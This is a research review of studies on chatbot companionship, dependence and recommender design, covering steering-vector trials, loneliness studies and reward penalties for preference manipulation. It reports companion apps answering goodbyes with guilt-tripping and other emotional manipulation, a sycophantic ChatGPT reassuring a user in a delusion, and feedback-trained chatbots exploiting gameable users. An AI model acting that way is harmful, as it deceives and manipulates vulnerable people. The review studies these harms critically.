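The most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, published in December 2025 by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. To control how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it produces a reply. Adding the vector to the model Llama-3.1-70B made it warmer, more personal and readier to claim feelings. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the strength from −1 to +1, and at 0 the model behaves as usual.

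A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking the chatbot to change its manner. When the researchers simulated users making such requests, the steered model's score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking changed by less than 0.25 points, compared with about 4 points for models that had only written instructions.

The 3,534 participants were British adults in two studies. In the main study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five λ settings, a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a topic, either personal matters or British policy. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

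In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding chatbots, and the rest from people tiring of the relationship-seeking ones.

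Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This sadness, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with the warmer chatbots, even though people felt less and less understood by their chatbot. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. At the end of the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot were about 6 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect.

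The researchers treat this sadness as a sign of wanting, as distinct from liking, but it is a loose sign. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people can be sad that something has ended without feeling an urge to return to it. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot and for roughly how long, so they had little chance to overuse it, and the trial can't show whether anyone would have used it compulsively.

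To check what participants had said, the researchers told them at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44 percent said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies a rate of around 28 percent there, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Goodbye rates did not differ overall between warm and cold chatbots, because the coldest one also drew many goodbyes.

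Medium doses had the most effect. Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claims to have lived a life puts people off. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 behaved like one set to λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

That peak is an average and may not be the best setting for any particular person. If half the participants responded most strongly at 0 and half at 1, the average could still be highest in the middle. Each participant tried only one setting, so the trial can't show whether people's individual peaks differ. A company could find out by varying the setting for the same user over several weeks.

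The dial changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 percent, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be due to sycophancy.

Despite this, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. People who talked about personal matters ended up slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct harm.

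### Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues estimated how each person's liking for the chatbot (how engaging and likeable they found it) and wanting (their separation distress) changed over time.

| Liking over the month | Wanting over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

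The researchers see signs of developing dependency in the 23.0 percent of people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Only the direction of each trend counted, so a very small fall in liking and a very small rise in sadness were enough. The figure is also lower than chance would produce. Wanting rose in 68.2 percent of people and liking fell in 41.1 percent, so if the two had been unrelated, 28 percent (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown both. Liking and wanting mostly moved in the same direction.

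The comparison between chatbots is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fell into this group, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the group included roughly 25 percent of people who talked to the relationship-seeking chatbot and 21 percent of those who talked to the relationship-avoiding one. Most people in the group would probably have been in it with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too. The statistical support is also weak. The researchers used a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, which the usual two-sided test would double to 0.05.

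The result was stronger when warm chatbots had personal conversations with people, which is closer to how people use companion apps. Compared with cold chatbots that discussed policy, there was one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27 percent versus 18 percent.

### Why remembering the user changed so little

Half of the participants in the main study used a chatbot with memory. Another language model summarised each conversation, including facts about the person and their feelings, and the chatbot received these summaries with an instruction to use them. Participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for chatbots without memory. Memory made no measurable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or to their emotional or social health. But it did make the chatbot seem slightly more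 like a friend, by 3 points, and AI in general seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points.

This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot becomes hard to leave just by having a lot of information about someone. But the worry about personalised AI is that a chatbot will be rewarded for using that information to keep the person talking. A chatbot with memory may have a record that a user's sister is ill, but nothing in the trial rewarded it for learning whether mentioning her makes that user talk for longer.

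The trial also measured only what recalling earlier days added, because a chatbot without memory still responds to everything a person says in the current conversation. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking chatbots seemed 13 points more personalised than the others, which suggests that people can mistake general warmth for personal attention. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions, if being remembered drew some users in and others found it creepy.

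### Which users fare worse

In Kirk's trial, everyone talked for about the same time each day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that set only a minimum of five minutes a day. The researchers gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Most people did little more than the minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

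Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused the long conversations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely.

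People with a strong tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the study. People who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on ChatGPT, as did those who trusted it more or thought of it as a friend. These look like differences in general susceptibility to chatbots. Fang and colleagues treat these associations as leads for further research, because they examined many traits and could not randomly assign any of them.

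One of their results comes closer to showing a match between a person and a stimulus. The researchers randomly assigned voice users a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The same voice apparently affected men and women differently, which is what a match term describes. The study made many exploratory comparisons, though, so this result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a company could use it knowing only each user's gender.

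Dependence did not come only from companionship, since heavy users given non-personal topics became more dependent than heavy users who chose their own. The voices seemed to produce less dependence than text at the same daily duration, but that comparison is misleading because the voices made people talk for longer. Five minutes a day was below average for the engaging voice (6.2 minutes) but above average for text (4.4 minutes).

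People who seek out companion chatbots may be quite different from paid volunteers. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Asking people why they use a chatbot evidently misses much of what they do with it. Only 12 percent of these users gave companionship as their main reason, but 51 percent described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93 percent of the 237 people who donated their chats had at least one companionship conversation.

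People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among intensive users. Among people with other motives, more intensive use went with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.30), while intensive and light companionship users had about the same well-being (0.30 − 0.31, or about zero). Part of the positive link may reflect enthusiasm, since the intensity scale counts emotional connection as well as time. Unlike intensity, willingness to confide in chatbots was linked to lower well-being among companionship users. Neither the intensity pattern nor the confiding pattern was clear when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated motive.

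Stanford's news story on the survey, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), claims more than the data support. It reports that users with few offline friends felt lonelier after turning to chatbots for emotional support, but the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether they became lonelier. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that the negative link between companionship use and well-being was stronger among people with few close ties. For chatbot use as a whole, the positive link between intensity and well-being was stronger for people with small social networks (about 0.36) than for people with large ones (about 0.14).

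SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a September 2026 paper by Zhang Qiyang and colleagues in Singapore, which argues that AI companions help people who already have friends and harm people who don't. The Character.AI data support only part of this argument. People with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so as a group they could bear more of any harm even if each of them were no more sensitive than anyone else. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, suggests that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. Interviews can't separate the chatbot's effect from the way the person's life was already going.

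Studies that follow people over time give some support to the idea of a vicious circle. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness. The researchers called their analysis exploratory, and chatbot use did not predict a later fall in social connection. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a two-year study led by Aalto University found that companions comforted users at first but could later draw them away from other people.

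In a November 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, a comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants (84 percent) used AI mainly for productivity, and they reported asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to a chatbot. AI can apparently make people slightly lonelier because it is useful, even if they don't find it hard to resist.

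### Goodbyes and personality changes

Replies to "goodbye" are the clearest case of chatbots working against what users have just said they want. In a 2025 working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues used simulated users to chat with popular companion apps and then try to leave. The apps answered about 37 percent of these farewells with emotional manipulation. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. One app designed for well-being did none of this.

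De Freitas's team then tried the same tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative reply engaged up to 14 times as much as those who received a neutral one, though the baseline was low because people normally leave soon after saying goodbye. Those who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid these tactics.

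These replies count as exploits, but they exploit weaknesses that many people share. The experiments did not match the tactic to the user, for instance by using guilt only on people who feel guilty easily. They also don't show how the apps came to behave this way. A designer may have written the behaviour in, training for engagement may have produced it, or the models may have learned it from romantic fiction.

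Companies can also hurt attached users by changing a chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, 20 percent of those about Replika and 15 percent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

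The share of posts can't be read as a share of users, because people who are upset write more, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably keener on it than most. De Freitas adds that words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis, and that attachment to an AI can make people feel secure and supported. The larger rise on the Replika forum is consistent with the app's focus on intimate relationships, but Replika's users may also have been different from the start.

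### Types of overuse and the scales that measure it

People who say they can't stop using chatbots describe quite different habits. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Karen Shen and colleagues read 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who reported this problem. They identified a main type of addiction in 224 of these entries.

| Type | Entries | What holds the user | Common background or feature |
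|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Stories and invented worlds | Excessive daydreaming |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A bond with one or more characters | Loneliness |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | An endless series of questions | Instant answers |

Most research has focused on companionship, but roleplay was the most common type here. What helped people stop also seemed to depend on the type. Of those who tried making more real friends, all four companion users found it helpful, but none of the three roleplayers did. Writing, drawing, gaming and other hobbies mostly worked for the roleplayers. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that different people depend on different things.

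Some accounts also illustrate how AI that generates content on request could affect people with rare susceptibilities. One person wrote of wanting a very specific kind of sexual interaction that no other source could have supplied. Another had been fixated on a television character, found chatbots that played him, and soon had little time for anything else.

Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55 percent mentioned being preoccupied with the chatbot, 32 percent mentioned conflict with work, study or the rest of life, and 23 percent mentioned failing to cut down. Shen and colleagues point out that these match the standard components of behavioural addiction. Their method partly guaranteed this, because they searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept posts that fitted existing definitions. The accounts show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are.

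Questionnaires could measure problematic chatbot use. Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues published a Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024, and several others have followed. The OpenAI and MIT trial used one scale for emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and another for problematic use, which covers excessive and compulsive use that does harm. After a week, participants averaged 1.45 on the first and 1.20 on the second, close to the minimum score of 1. The later differences between groups were therefore mostly between people with few symptoms.

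Averaging answers to many questions also mixes enthusiasm with loss of control. Suppose a scale has two items, one about thinking of the chatbot often and one about failing to cut down. A person who answers 5 and 1 gets the same score as one who answers 1 and 5, but only the second is using it compulsively. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of chatbot addiction, so there is no accepted cut-off. In one survey that Shen and colleagues cite, chatbot dependence scores correlated moderately with internet and smartphone dependence. This suggests that susceptibility is partly general, though a tendency to agree with such questions would also produce some correlation.

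A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concludes that the evidence so far does not show either addiction or true attachment. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had already objected to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in a 2025 paper, *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. Such critics mainly point to the lack of users whose lives are demonstrably impaired. In psychology, attachment usually means relying on a particular figure for safety and comfort, which is more than feeling sad that a paid study is nearly over.

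These criticisms seem right about the averages. Neither of the month-long trials found anything like addiction in typical users, and researchers can't verify the stories in the Reddit studies. But Shen's team quotes a person who repeatedly deleted and reinstalled a chatbot app and had lost interest in everything else. If the account is accurate, that person's use was compulsive.

### Sycophancy and one man's three-week conversation

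In 2024, Williams and colleagues warned, after experiments on simulated users, that training chatbots on user feedback could make them harmful. OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

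According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company also reported that memory of a user could make the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened generally. Outsiders have not been able to test this explanation, which comes from the company that made the mistake and had the data. It describes a model that became more agreeable to everyone, and does not show that ChatGPT had learned to pick out vulnerable users, as Williams's chatbots did.

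The best-documented case of a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusion began in May 2025, when Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had founded a new branch of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times*, who obtained the whole transcript, reported that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the theory, and it replied that the theory was almost certainly not real.

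The journalists also gave other chatbots, including a version of Gemini, parts of the transcript to continue. Their replies supported the claim of a world-changing discovery much as ChatGPT's had. A language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so it is likely to continue agreeing after hundreds of pages in which both sides treat a claim as true, even if that claim would look absurd in a new chat. A long conversation can therefore adapt a chatbot's replies to one person's weak point without any training on that person, and Brooks's hope of having found something important shaped every reply he got.

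Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks with automated classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed. More than 85 percent showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was special. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update when the conversation began, so that update can't have caused this behaviour, although the model that replaced it was still trained partly on human approval.

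The transcript shows what the chatbot said, but not whether Brooks would have stayed well without the chatbot or whether approval ratings caused these particular replies. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and the claims about the company's motives in his suit and others are allegations.

Cases like his are rare as a share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of the first group would have been ill anyway, but trials of the size run so far could not detect harm to so small a share of users. Among the 2,028 people in Kirk's main study, one or two would be expected to show such signs in a given week. If a chatbot made them much worse, the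 average for the whole study would barely change.

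## Safeguards in the objective, training and testing

Adding safety data and filtering conversations did not reliably stop Williams and colleagues' chatbots from exploiting gameable users, because the training still rewarded them for doing so. A more direct safeguard is to change the reward. Most proposals concern recommender systems and start from the problem that a feed can gain clicks by changing the people who use it.

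### Penalising shifts in what people like

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a four-step method for predicting, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change people.

1. Learn how preferences move. The researchers train a model on old records of which items a feed offered people and which ones they chose. The model estimates a person's preferences from their history, and training corrects it when those preferences fail to predict the next choice.

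2. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts what a person would choose from the new feed's first list. The researchers add that choice to the person's history as if it had happened, let the feed respond, and repeat.

3. Define "safe shifts". Nobody can list every good and bad way for tastes to change, so the researchers pick two reference paths that they somewhat trust. In one, the person's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they drift as they would if the feed showed items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

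4. Penalise departures. The training values each item the person chooses three times, using the preferences they have by then, the ones they started with and the ones they would have had with the random feed:

reward = value now + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-feed preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two reference paths count. If a feed makes someone enjoy outrage and then supplies it, the first term is high but the other two are low.

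The researchers tested this on simulated users, giving the three terms equal weight. The table shows the average totals for feeds that planned one step ahead and feeds that used reinforcement learning to plan further ahead.

| Feed | Value now | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
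| One step, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-term feed got the most engagement, but judged by their original preferences, users would have found its items worthless. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

These feeds were trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on a model learned from records, and when the feeds were trained that way, the penalised feed still scored higher, at 15.5 compared with 3.4 for the unpenalised feed. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised feed's score at 7.2. A company relying on that model would have ranked the two feeds correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

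The penalty trains the feed to raise this same sum, so a higher sum shows that the training worked but doesn't show that people would be better off. The researchers built the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which rewarded a long-term feed for pushing people towards those tastes. The method also needs a formula for how preferences lead to choices, and real people's choices may not follow it.

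### The trouble with baselines

Both reference paths are questionable. Measuring against initial preferences counts all personal growth as damage. Measuring against a random feed allows for some change, but a person without a recommender doesn't watch random videos and might instead read or see friends.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, which introduced Bob and his conspiracy theories, also shows that a system can serve someone badly by following their initial wishes. In one example, Charlie starts therapy with a chatbot while endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot's reward is based on his views on the first day, it will encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet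 and keeps him one, even if he is miserable.

They also consider a stricter rule, which allows a system to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing. Bob's earlier and later selves want opposite things, so this rule prevents the system from acting at all.

The penalty could stop a feed from creating a susceptibility, but not from using one that already exists. The model infers preferences from choices, so if someone already can't stop watching true crime, the baseline includes that habit. A feed can then show this person true crime until three in the morning without shifting their preferences from the baseline, so the penalty doesn't apply.

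### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose giving the system no credit for changing people. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political views are an example. Training then counts only the reward that reaches the system by paths that avoid the delicate part.

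In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, showing a left-wing user eight right-wing posts before 22 left-wing ones raised the expected clicks from 12 to 17.3, because the right-wing posts made the user more likely to click on the left-wing ones. A path-specific objective can value the clicks as if the chance of a click on a left-wing post had stayed at its original 40 percent. The sequence is then worth 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.4 = 9.6 clicks, less than the original 12, so the system has no reason to choose it.

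The system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has the goal of reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short way along a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

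The researchers tested the method in the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had used, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it did not stop the drift. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their interests a little.

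Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects of ordinary recommending are harmless, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that this is hard to prove. If the videos that most interest someone also radicalise them, a feed can radicalise them even when its objective doesn't reward the change. Carroll's penalty would apply to that shift, but also to harmless ones. Both methods need a model of how people would have developed otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't isolate the effect along one causal path.

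### What people want to like

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both methods ignore whether the person welcomes the change. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. Carroll's penalty could lower the score of a feed that gradually changed his taste by showing him good recipes, and a path-specific objective would give the feed no credit for succeeding.

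A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys something but wishes they didn't, which is close to what susceptibility means here. Unlike the other two methods, using meta-preferences could protect the person who already watches too much true crime, provided the system knows they would rather not.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing something likely to change their tastes, as film ratings warn about content, and let them decline. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, for example that they like 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference. Ashton and Franklin report no experiment testing either idea. The warnings would require predicting how each item will affect a person, so they depend on the kind of model that Carroll and colleagues tried to build.

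A system could also learn to change users' meta-preferences. A viewer who wishes to watch less might stop minding how much they watch after months of videos chosen to have that effect. Ashton and Franklin recognise this danger but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could do this. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences, which can change from one moment to the next.

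### Ranking by what people say they want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this idea on real people in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they ideally would want to. They then trained a separate model for each kind of answer, to predict it from people's reactions to other articles, including whether they would save an article for later. New participants reacted to 42 of the articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten.

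The two models recommended different articles to 2,504 people. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend one about a celebrity paternity scandal.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
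| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Ranking by ideals reduced clicks by nearly a quarter, but people said they would pay about 19 percent more for the service. Everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the later ratings include people who would normally have scrolled past. Each person was given only one article, and people may say that financial advice helped them because it sounds helpful. Still, the results show that a model can learn the difference between what individuals want and what they wish they wanted, and that clicks alone favour the first, which is the wrong one by this standard.

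For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. The engagement algorithm showed angrier posts than a chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers re-sorted the collected posts by how much each user said they wanted to see such content, the resulting feed contained less anger and hostility towards political opponents, but it may also have favoured posts that users already agreed with. Nobody used the re-sorted feed, so its effect on time spent is unknown.

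Changing a feed need not reduce engagement much. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of American desktop users for six months. The trial had 9,386 participants and tested five rankings, which promoted constructive posts or reliable news rather than what users said they wanted to see. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Political hostility fell slightly, but the researchers found no effect on well-being.

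Some of the loss of engagement may also be temporary. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube's watch time was down 0.5 percent three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but up after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. These results give companies a reason to consider long-term use, although people who keep returning to a feed may do so out of compulsion.

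### What a survey answer can reveal

Five of the seven companies at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper already used surveys in ranking. Few users respond, so companies train models to predict how the rest would have answered. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation in actual answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats survey answers as users' true satisfaction, but how well they reflect it depends heavily on the question.

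Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asked randomly chosen users how well a video they had just seen matched their interests, trained a model on the answers and modestly boosted videos with high predicted scores. In a trial with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent and engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

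Meta did not ask whether people were glad to have spent the time, so this apparent gain may not be a gain for everyone. Someone who can't stop watching true crime would truthfully answer that the next clip matches their interests very well. The new ranking also surfaces more niche videos, so it could cater to an unusual susceptibility better than the old one did. A question such as "Do you wish you had stopped earlier?" would be more useful, at least for users who notice that they have a problem.

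Researchers are also trying to get fuller answers from users. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview prompts people to think through what they want from a feed, and they then compare the resulting feed with a baseline. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants completed a survey of their values and tried to pick out the feed that reflected one of them. Users must first be able to recognise such a feed, but recognising it doesn't show that they would find it easier to stop using.

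People's stated priorities may be a poor guide to what they reward in a chatbot. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that ignored individual differences ranked pairs of AI responses correctly 65.8 percent of the time. None of four ways of adding people's stated priorities detectably improved this, and adding feedback from the same person's other conversations improved it by only 0.13 percentage points. People may describe their priorities badly, or they may reward answers that go against those priorities. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the ratings as correct. The tiny gain from personal feedback suggests that ordinary users' ratings contain little individual taste for a chatbot to learn.

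### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

After withdrawing its sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and that behaviour problems could block a model's launch. Measuring long-term satisfaction would not catch a case like Bob's, because he is perfectly satisfied in the end.

OpenAI also began to test directly for dependence, which *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. An automated grader judged 97 percent of the updated GPT-5's behaviour acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50 percent for the August version. Clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesirable replies from the update than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another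 on 71 to 77 percent of judgments across the mental health topics they rated, so even experts often differ about what a good reply is.

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which another model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The length matters because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening.

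In these tests, 3.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies violated the policy on reliance, compared with 1.1 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two models largely comparable because only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. But small differences per reply can add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have about a 20 percent chance of containing at least one with the old model and a 55 percent chance with the new one. OpenAI chose hard cases for the tests, so these are not rates for ordinary users. Its trials with real users showed no increase in violations, and it said it would investigate the discrepancy.

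Such tests check whether a chatbot's words break a policy. They don't track whether individual users become dependent over time, and a chatbot could become hard to stop using without ever breaking the policy.

Developers could also limit what a chatbot remembers, and ChatGPT's users can turn memory off. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that limiting memory alone would change little. Memory can also protect people. OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that only become clear over time. These summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference for replies with or without them.

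### Why average scores miss harm to a few

Suppose a new chatbot lowers the well-being of 2 percent of its users by a full standard deviation, a large drop, and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, a trial comparing the new chatbot with the old one would need about 39,000 people in each group. If the researchers knew in advance who the 2 percent were and enrolled only them, about 16 people in each group would be enough.

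Most trials are far too small for the first approach, and companies rarely know enough for the second. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. They warn that an average change of 1 percent may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of users, and that diet videos, harmless to most people, could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Platforms at the workshop disagreed about how common such differences are.

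A compliance score has the same problem. A chatbot that gives every user three bad replies in a hundred scores 97 percent, and so does one that gives 97 out of 100 users only good replies and the other three only bad ones. Reporting results for each user would reveal the difference. Companies can also train a system to improve results for the worst-affected group. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user.

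### Matched users and behaviour benchmarks

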